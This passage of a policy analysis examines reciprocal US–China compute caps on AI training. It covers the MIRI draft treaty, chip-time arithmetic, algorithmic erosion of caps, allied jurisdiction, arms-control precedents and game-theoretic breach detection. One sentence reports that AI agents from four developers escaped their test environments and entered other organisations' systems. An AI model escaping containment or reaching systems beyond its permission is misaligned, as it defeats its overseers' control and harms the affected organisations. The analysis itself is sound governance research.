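The strictest limit on training is a thousandth of the loosest. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes more than three years even if no chip is ever idle, so in practice Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would constrain developers before their limit on training did.

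### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty of November 2025 combines a limit on training runs with control over chips and research.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
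| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but below these bans | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on new models starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they do not expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, and left a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Some of these are public and cannot be recalled, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train them.

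The 16-chip limit keeps large runs out of unmonitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The limit also applies to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and it treats chips in different places as one cluster if fast links join them. Governments would have 120 days to gather all larger clusters into declared sites. Owners could keep running existing models there as long as inspectors could confirm that they were doing nothing else. Otherwise, the chips would have to be switched off.

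A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to show inspectors its code and data and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision and the rest would stop. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Even so, limits on research are the hardest to enforce by reciprocity. A government that discovers a rival's secret research can resume its own,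 but it may not know how far behind it is, and the rival keeps what it has learned.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

### Converting a cap into chips and days

A limit in FLOP becomes easier to judge once it is translated into chips and time. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s). In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so

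training time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 145 days on 100,000 chips.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 4 years |
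| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 145 days |

Lower precision shortens these times, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, about two and a half times the speed used here. At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches to lower precision finishes sooner but doesn't get a larger allowance.

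The last row shows why a low limit on training runs also needs a limit on chips. If each side keeps 100,000 H100s for inference, either could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon. A breach that small would bring little advantage, but the same chips could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months. With 10,000 chips, that run would take about four years, giving the other side far longer to respond. The MIRI draft allows for annual limits on chip production for this reason. Limiting chips also leaves less capacity for inference, which makes restraint less attractive to both governments.

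### Whether equal numbers restrain equally

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and compute for such runs has grown about fivefold a year. There is no reliable public data on how this compute is split between the United States and China. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's used 10²⁵.

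A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute each side used to train its best model. Neither side may train another model with that much compute, so the leader keeps its better models and the gap between them stays the same. The gap can close later, once algorithms improve enough for models trained under the cap to surpass the leader's old ones. From then on, both sides' best models are trained under the same compute limit.

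A cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stop the leader from increasing its training compute but let the follower grow until it reached the cap, which would take a year at fivefold annual growth. The leader would then lose its lead in training compute, which it might accept only if it feared a race more than it valued being ahead.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would restrain neither side at first, so the two governments could use the time to set up inspections. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the leader would reach the cap after about 1.4 years and the follower would catch up after about 2.9. A high equal cap therefore only delays the loss of the leader's advantage, and by then both sides have much more powerful AI.

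Equal limits on chips would be even more lopsided. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI counts that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Under an equal ceiling of one million, China would have to switch off about a tenth of its known chips. The United States and its allies, which probably own most of the rest, would have to switch off the great majority of theirs.

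### Equal, proportional and stepped ceilings

The ceiling affects C − R, the amount each government loses per period if the cap collapses. We can roughly compare possible ceilings using Gan's payoff formula, in which survival is worth 1 and full strategic control another 4.

Suppose the leader expects 70% of the control from a race. Its R is then 0.6 × (1 + 2.8) − 0.8 = 1.48, while the follower's is 0.52. Suppose also that equal ceilings produce equal control, and that proportional ceilings, which allow each side the same fraction of its present compute, preserve the 70:30 split. Stepped ceilings start proportional and converge over time. The table shows them at the halfway point, with a split of 60:40. Its last two columns show what happens once the follower makes enough chips to expect half the control from a race.

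| Ceiling | Leader's loss if the cap collapses | Follower's loss | Leader's loss once a race would be even | Follower's loss once a race would be even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.02 | 1.98 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Proportional | 1.74 | 1.26 | 2.22 | 0.78 |
| Stepped, at halfway | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 1.14 |

The shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. While the leader is well ahead, an equal ceiling gives it the smaller stake and makes it more likely to leave than the follower. A proportional ceiling keeps the leader in, but it weakens as the follower stops depending on foreign chips. The follower would then have 30% of the control under the treaty when it could expect 50% without it. Ratios such as those in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 carry the same risk when the weaker side is growing faster.

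Stepped ceilings can track this change. The leader keeps an advantage in the early years, while the follower can expect a higher allowance later, which it would forfeit by breaking the cap. The steps should follow fixed dates, because a ceiling that rose with the follower's chip production would reward it for building factories. The follower also runs the risk that the leader could enjoy its advantage for years and leave the treaty just before the ceilings became equal.

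Any cap based on present compute needs an agreed starting count. Both sides then have a reason to build as much as they can before signing, and to exaggerate what they have.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Developers can achieve more each year under a fixed FLOP cap, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold reduction a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

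More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. It used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the remaining progress to better methods. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI found published estimates between 1.1-fold and 300-fold a year. The Epoch AI author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

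The highest recent estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It estimates progress at 16- or 60-fold a year, depending on the method of combining the levels. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Fast erosion supports MIRI's case for restricting research, but the forecast's interval overlaps with Epoch AI's. These figures also measure how quickly developers catch up with abilities other models already have. Some of that speed probably comes from distilling newer, larger models, and a cap would cut off the supply of those.

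| Improvement a year | Estimate | Today's equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 |
| 3x | Older estimate in the MIRI draft | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
| 20x | MIRI | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 |

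A cap might itself slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because some improvements save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from small language models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. They estimate that all known improvements together cut compute needs less than a hundredfold at small scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference comes from improvements that save more as runs grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of its predecessor's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise credits the transformer with savings of 10- to 50-fold at large scale, while some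 later changes save no training compute.

If this is right, keeping runs from growing would also deny developers some of these savings. Epoch AI calculates that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply savings of only about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. But their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks the more likely reason is better data, which a compute cap does not limit.

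A cap can delay AI progress even if it becomes less effective over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 at the frontier in recent years. That is a little over half the recent pace, though the uncertainty range runs from about a fifth to nine tenths of it.

To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s can reach in about eight days. The 16-chip limit would then have to fall as well, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*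 (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year.

The MIRI draft restricts research mainly to avoid this downward spiral. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, because states can't adjust a cap for a discovery nobody has announced. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

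Under their draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing accept it. Either government can therefore keep an outdated cap in place by refusing to agree. A treaty could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless both governments voted to stop it. Because estimates run from 2- to 20-fold a year, any schedule would be partly a guess, and correcting it would require regular tests of models trained just below the cap.

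### Whether compute can serve as tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank R Street, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreements. It says AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" because a model's parameter count reveals little about its capability, and because a research programme that keeps an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it.

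R Street is right about parameters, since a small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on little. But the proposals compared here limit training compute, which reflects both model size and the amount of data. Compute also tracks capability fairly well when methods stay the same. Within the LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues studied, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points of capability, equal to roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. This evidence comes from twelve models by one company, and compute had noticeably less effect in one family than in the other two. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too, since two ships of equal weight could differ in guns, armour and speed.

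R Street's point about research programmes is stronger, since two laboratories testing new algorithms on a few chips may look alike from outside. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is easier to spot from outside because it occupies 100,000 H100s for months. Compute therefore works best as a measure near the frontier, and less well as the cap falls towards what a few chips can do.

A compute cap also needs to be revised much more often than a limit on naval tonnage. R Street acknowledges that the naval limits of 1922 appeared to work for about a decade. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute cap left unchanged for a decade would end up allowing models that would have required about 60 million times as much compute as the cap permitted when it was set.

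## Deciding which states and firms are bound, and winning their consent

A cap on the United States alone would not reassure Beijing, because American companies could train above it in other countries. In May 2025, for example, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, one gigawatt can power a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many frontier chips as China is known to have. That many chips could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Allies with AI companies of their own, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could also train above the cap and share the results with Washington.

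Chinese companies can likewise train on chips outside China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services, without importing any hardware.

### Whose limit a training run falls under

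If an American developer trains a model on chips in Abu Dhabi rented from an Emirati company, a treaty could hold either the United States or the United Arab Emirates responsible for the training run.

| Rule | Whose limit applies | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | The Emirates' | Train in a country outside the treaty |
| Home of the chips' owner | The Emirates' | Rent from an owner based outside the treaty |
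| Home of the developer | The United States' | Train through a foreign subsidiary |

A limit on the size of training runs can use all three rules at once, so that each state is responsible for runs on its territory and for runs its companies carry out abroad. A ceiling on chips needs a single rule, because otherwise the same chips would count against two countries' allowances. Location is probably the best choice, since inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can trace an owner through a chain of subsidiaries. But this rule lets American companies use the allowances of US allies as well as that of the United States.

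### National ceilings or one ceiling for the alliance

Suppose a treaty lets the United States and China keep a million chips each, and lets five American allies keep half a million each. The alliance then has 3.5 million chips to China's one million. If strategic control is proportional to the number of chips, China has 22% of it under the treaty, and its treaty payoff (C in Gan's formula) is 1.5 per period. If China also expects half the control from a race, its race payoff (R) is 1.0, so it loses 0.5 per period when the cap collapses. If the whole alliance instead shared one ceiling equal to China's, China would lose 1.5 per period.

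This example assumes that Washington could use every allied chip as its own. An ally that kept its chips for itself would add less to American power, and a separate allowance for it would be easier to justify. China cannot know in advance which allies would do this, so it would be prudent to count them all.

A single ceiling has to be divided among the allies, and few governments would want Washington to decide how many data centres they may build. The allies could divide the ceiling among themselves, as the fifteen members of the European Union did with their joint target under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions. Some countries took on larger cuts, while others were allowed increases. If they missed the joint target, each country was responsible for its own share. The alliance could also let members trade chip allowances, as long as it told China about each trade.

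Gulf states are harder to assign to a side. The United Arab Emirates has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and also does business with China. A compute treaty could count the country's chips toward the cap of whichever side supplied them, which would give each supplier a reason to watch where its exports went.

### Who answers for a company's breach

Private companies train most frontier models, so a government could let a favoured company exceed the cap and then deny any part in it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 deals with a similar problem by making states authorise, supervise and bear responsibility for their companies' activities in space. A compute cap needs the same rule. When a company operates abroad, both its home state and the host state should have to stop a forbidden run, because either may be unable to do so alone.

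But it would be dangerous to treat every breach of a cap as a deliberate act by the state. A company may miscount, or hide a run from its own government. Software could exceed a limit without anyone ordering it to. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that AI agents from four American developers have escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The treaty could give the responsible government a short deadline to stop the run and secure the model, and treat the breach as the government's own only if it failed to act.

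Companies may be easier to persuade than governments. As Reddy points out, a developer that holds back alone risks losing customers and investors to its competitors. A cap on all developers removes much of that risk, although it still hurts companies that expected to win. Yet companies have had little part in the talks between the US and Chinese governments. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, calls their absence a key gap and expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage.

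### Retaliation with more than two parties

A government can limit a tariff to one country, but it cannot limit the effects of a training run that way. If China lifts its own cap in response to an Emirati breach, its new models also affect the United States, Japan and every other state that complied. Those states must then either race or fall behind.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. One weakness was that it ended for all five if any one of them gave notice to leave, as Japan did in 1934. R Street cites Japan's exit as a warning about agreements that favour whoever leaves first. The exit also freed Britain and the United States from the limits they had agreed with each other, although neither had broken the treaty.

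Small states can lose a great deal from a race they take no part in. In Gan's formula, while the main powers keep the cap, a state that pauses and has no share of strategic control gets a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, where 0.9 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the main powers race, that chance drops to 0.6 and the small state's payoff drops to 0.4.

The threat to match a small state's breach is also hard to believe. Suppose an Emirati breach lowers China's payoff by 0.3 per period, while lifting the cap and starting a race with the United States would lower it by 1.5. China would do better to ignore the breach, and the Emirati government could work this out in advance. China would have a reason to respond in full only if it thought that Washington was behind the breach or that other allies would follow.

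Withholding chips suits such cases better. The Emirates imports its AI chips, so Washington could cut off supplies while the United States and China both kept the cap. The two main powers could rely on reciprocity between themselves and withhold chips from dependent partners that exceeded the limit. This works less well against allies that Washington depends on. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, Taiwan makes most of the advanced logic dies, and the Netherlands makes the lithography machines. Washington would need their agreement before it could promise China that the alliance would comply.

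Adding parties also makes a breach more likely. Suppose each party has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year. With two parties, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 33%. With twelve parties, it is 91%. If any breach releases every party from the cap, a treaty that covers the whole alliance is more likely to collapse, even though it seems more reassuring. The cap could survive an ally's breach if China gained only the right to exceed its own limit by the same amount, and lost that right once the ally was back under its limit. China could also let the United States offset the breach by reducing the US allowance.

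### The dispute over British and French warheads

The Soviet Union and the United States argued for decades about whether to count the weapons of American allies. In May 1972, near the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Soviet side declared that it would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines for the United States and its NATO allies together, including 41 American ones. If the allies went beyond the nine they had or were building, the Soviet Union claimed the right to add a corresponding number. This would in effect have set a single ceiling for the alliance, which the Soviet Union could enforce by adding one submarine for each one over the allies' limit. The United States rejected the claim, and the agreement limited only the two countries that signed it.

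The dispute returned in talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut Soviet missiles of this type in Europe to the number Britain and France had, which Moscow put at 162, if the United States deployed none of its new ones. Washington refused. The British and French governments regarded their missiles as independent deterrents that the United States had no right to bargain away. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986, and the treaty he and Ronald Reagan signed the next year left out British and French weapons. Vladimir Putin raised the issue of those weapons again in February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in New START.

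Gorbachev could safely give way on British and French weapons because the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, while Britain and France had fewer than 1,000 between them. New START allowed each side only 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and the roughly 500 British and French warheads equal about a third of that limit. Allied forces matter more as the limit falls, so a compute cap low enough to hold back frontier AI would make even a medium-sized allied cluster significant.

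China would also have a better reason to count allied compute than Moscow had to count allied warheads. An American company can send code to a British data centre in minutes and bring back a finished model, whereas Britain could not have secretly lent the United States a submarine's missiles. The allies would have good reason to object if Washington negotiated limits on their data centres without them, as Britain and France did over their missiles.

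### What the leader would give up

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. The gap between finished models is smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), found that the best Chinese models scored only about 3% behind American ones on benchmarks in October 2026, compared with 15% early in the year. Scores tend to bunch near the top of a test, so this figure may understate the gap in ability. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which Beijing denies.

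If China has nearly caught up by these measures, the United States has less of a lead in models to lose, but a cap would stop it from using its advantage in compute, which could help it pull ahead again. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and treats compute as the most important ingredient. A low cap could preserve the present gap in models for a while but would not satisfy anyone who wants the gap to grow.

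The United States would also have to accept verification inside its own laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, and its plan gives outside evaluators continuing access to laboratories, much like employees have. Admitting inspectors from a rival state would be riskier, because they could learn how a laboratory trains its models or help steal them. China would face the same risk, and its current rules provide little basis for such access. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing right to be inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

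Ratification adds a domestic obstacle, because an American treaty needs the support of two thirds of senators present. A president could try instead to win ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as Richard Nixon did for the 1972 agreement on missiles, or sign an executive agreement alone. The next president could drop an executive agreement, and Trump has only two years left in office. China's leaders face no comparable vote, but they need to know that an American promise will outlast the government that made it. Allied parliaments would have to pass laws if the cap bound their companies.

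### The argument over whether to sign

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any such agreement. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect Beijing to cheat, as they say Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In their view, American companies would mostly obey because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

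Differences between the American and Chinese legal systems matter even under a reciprocal cap, which does not require Washington to trust Beijing. An American company that received a secret order to exceed the cap could challenge it in court, and its employees could go to the press. A Chinese company has fewer ways to resist. Equal inspections could therefore leave China more able to cheat than the United States. The legal differences could also slow an American response to Chinese cheating, if Congress had to change the law before companies could exceed the cap.

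The Treaty of Versailles is a weaker comparison because it limited the German army to 100,000 men without imposing similar limits on the victors. They therefore could not respond to a German violation by lifting limits on their own armies. They would have had to use sanctions or force, and Dodge and Hochberg rightly say that they lacked the political will. Versailles is better evidence about the risks of a cap on China alone than about a cap that binds both sides.

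They also think that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to a ban on certain uses of AI, but a compute cap avoids it because the cap applies before anyone uses the model.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent for as long as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten is achievable with strict enforcement. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section with this estimate.) But they also describe how badly enforcement works now, and cite a case where Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Even if enforcement improves, denial will become less effective once China can supply itself. For that period, they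 advise only going as fast as possible, which accepts the danger of a race.

The best argument for the United States to accept a cap is that it could trade an advantage it is likely to lose anyway for restraint that might last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Pausing alone for that long would use up most or all of the US lead, while a mutual cap could provide the same time without letting China overtake the United States.

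China may decide to wait, because with each year that its chip industry improves, its position in a race gets stronger and it can ask for better terms. Washington would have to offer something now, such as a stepped ceiling. It could also let China fill part of its allowance with American chips. Under a ceiling that both sides could verify, these imports would not increase the total China could own, and inspectors would have sales records for them. The offer may not be worth much to a government that already turns away H200s, but it would partly answer the complaint that the United States asks for restraint while holding China back.

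### What governments have said

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered a reciprocal compute cap. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has proposed limiting its own training in return for limits on the other's.

In May, Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue with the US on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could later help the two governments discuss a suspected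 breach of a compute cap, but it doesn't limit AI training.

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side. In June, he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

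Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but Washington had not yet published its own account. In the days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on chips, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened to respond. Keeping humans in control of weapons would not limit AI training, and the new restrictions suggest that Washington still prefers denying China chips to agreeing on reciprocal caps.

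Neither leader has shown much interest in slowing down. In September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he later called warnings about AI a hoax. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown either.

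But Beijing might not reject every mutual limit. Zhao points out that the Foreign Ministry was responding to Amodei's description of China and took no position on any particular way of pacing AI. Amodei wants global coordination that includes China, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead, block sales of advanced chips to China and prevent the theft and distillation of American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. A reciprocal cap would require Washington to accept at least some risk of that. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while the United States restricted its access to compute. Amodei's plan does not offer China an equal limit in return.

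Specialists who favour talks also expect them to produce less than a cap. At a Brookings Institution event in October, covered by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on testing models and containing them safely, which would not require either side to accept binding limits immediately. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. Technical exchanges could help with both problems. If they persuaded the two governments that a race was dangerous, they would also give each more to lose by breaking a cap.

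## Detecting a breach while it can still be answered

The threat to match a breach deters a state only if its rival would discover the breach in time. Until then, a state that secretly exceeds the cap receives T, the payoff from an unanswered breakout. If the breach stays hidden long enough, the state is better off breaking the cap even when punishment is certain to follow.

### What each month of delay costs

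The earlier formulas counted the whole delay before a response as one period. Suppose instead that a period is one month and that a breach goes unanswered for n months. Under grim trigger, the state that broke the cap gets T in each of those months and R in every later one, which adds up to

[T − δⁿ(T − R)]/(1 − δ).

Keeping the cap is worth C/(1 − δ), so it pays if

δⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.32. A one-month delay therefore requires a monthly discount factor of at least 0.32, and a four-month delay requires at least 0.75, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. For a chip-independent rival with T at 4.0 and R at 1.8, the same increase in delay raises the minimum from 0.68 to 0.91.

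Few governments are that impatient, since a monthly factor of 0.91 makes a payoff a year away worth about a third of the same payoff today. Delay matters mainly because it gives a breakout time to become decisive. Suppose that in each unanswered month, a breakout has a chance h of settling the contest for good. The condition then becomes

[δ(1 − h)]ⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The table shows the longest delay, in months, at which grim trigger still deters a government that discounts the future by 10% a year.

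| Chance per month that the breakout becomes decisive | Gan's payoffs | Rival better placed to race (R = 1.8) | Larger breakout too (T = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39.5 | 23.9 | 13.2 |
| 5% | 19.1 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.1 | 3.4 |

If chip independence raises both R and T this much, it cuts the tolerable delay to about a third. An inspection system fast enough for a rival that imports its chips may therefore be too slow for one that makes its own.

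### How large a lead secrecy allows

A developer can keep a finished model private for months. Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag, L, to their model of two firms. Each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys its model, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk. If one firm secretly races while the other keeps pace with safety research, which advances at speed g, the racing firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other notices. Both then race at the same top speed, so the lead never closes.

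Their Proposition 4 shows when the two firms can still sustain pacing. If the effective hazard of a race is below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot do so at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, they can do so at every lag, because a firm would not want to race even in secret. Between the cutoffs, there is a longest tolerable lag L*, at which racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing. (This middle result also requires that the hazard never reach the upper cutoff, however far the firms get ahead of safety.)

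In the earlier example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is constant above the safety level. If a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time, L* is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.87 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as the hazard approaches 1.0. Two governments that are very afraid of a race can therefore tolerate slow detection, while two that are only slightly afraid need to detect a breach almost at once.

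Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to evaluators based inside the company. For a compute cap, this means inspectors have to watch training itself instead of waiting for new products. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about treaties between states. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

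### The response window

Nuclear inspectors schedule their visits to detect a violation within a state's estimated breakout time, the time it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that AI has no comparable measure, because nobody can reliably predict how much a given amount of training will improve a model.

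Gan builds a substitute. Two countries agree to a 36-month pause, during which both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind and then secretly resumes development. Its catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/k,

where k is the share of the remaining gap that ideas spreading from the leader close each month. At the start, the follower makes u times as much progress from these ideas as from its own research. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the ideas account for 81% of the follower's initial progress and close about 11% of the gap a month. It catches up after 12 months.

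The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development once it learns of the breach. Gan's main example assumes the leader can restart immediately, so the window is also 12 months at first.

The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on, although neither country has improved its AI. Both keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. In the model, compute doubles every six months and therefore quadruples every year. Four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. After 12 months of compliance, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months it would need 5.7. Inspections that reliably uncovered a breach within ten months would be adequate at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower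 could catch up before they uncovered the breach.

### Paying for enough monitoring

Monitoring in Gan's game uncovers a breach at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that the other side catches in time receives R, provided the other side really does restart, and a country that escapes detection receives T. Cheating does not pay if

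e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w = 0.383/w.

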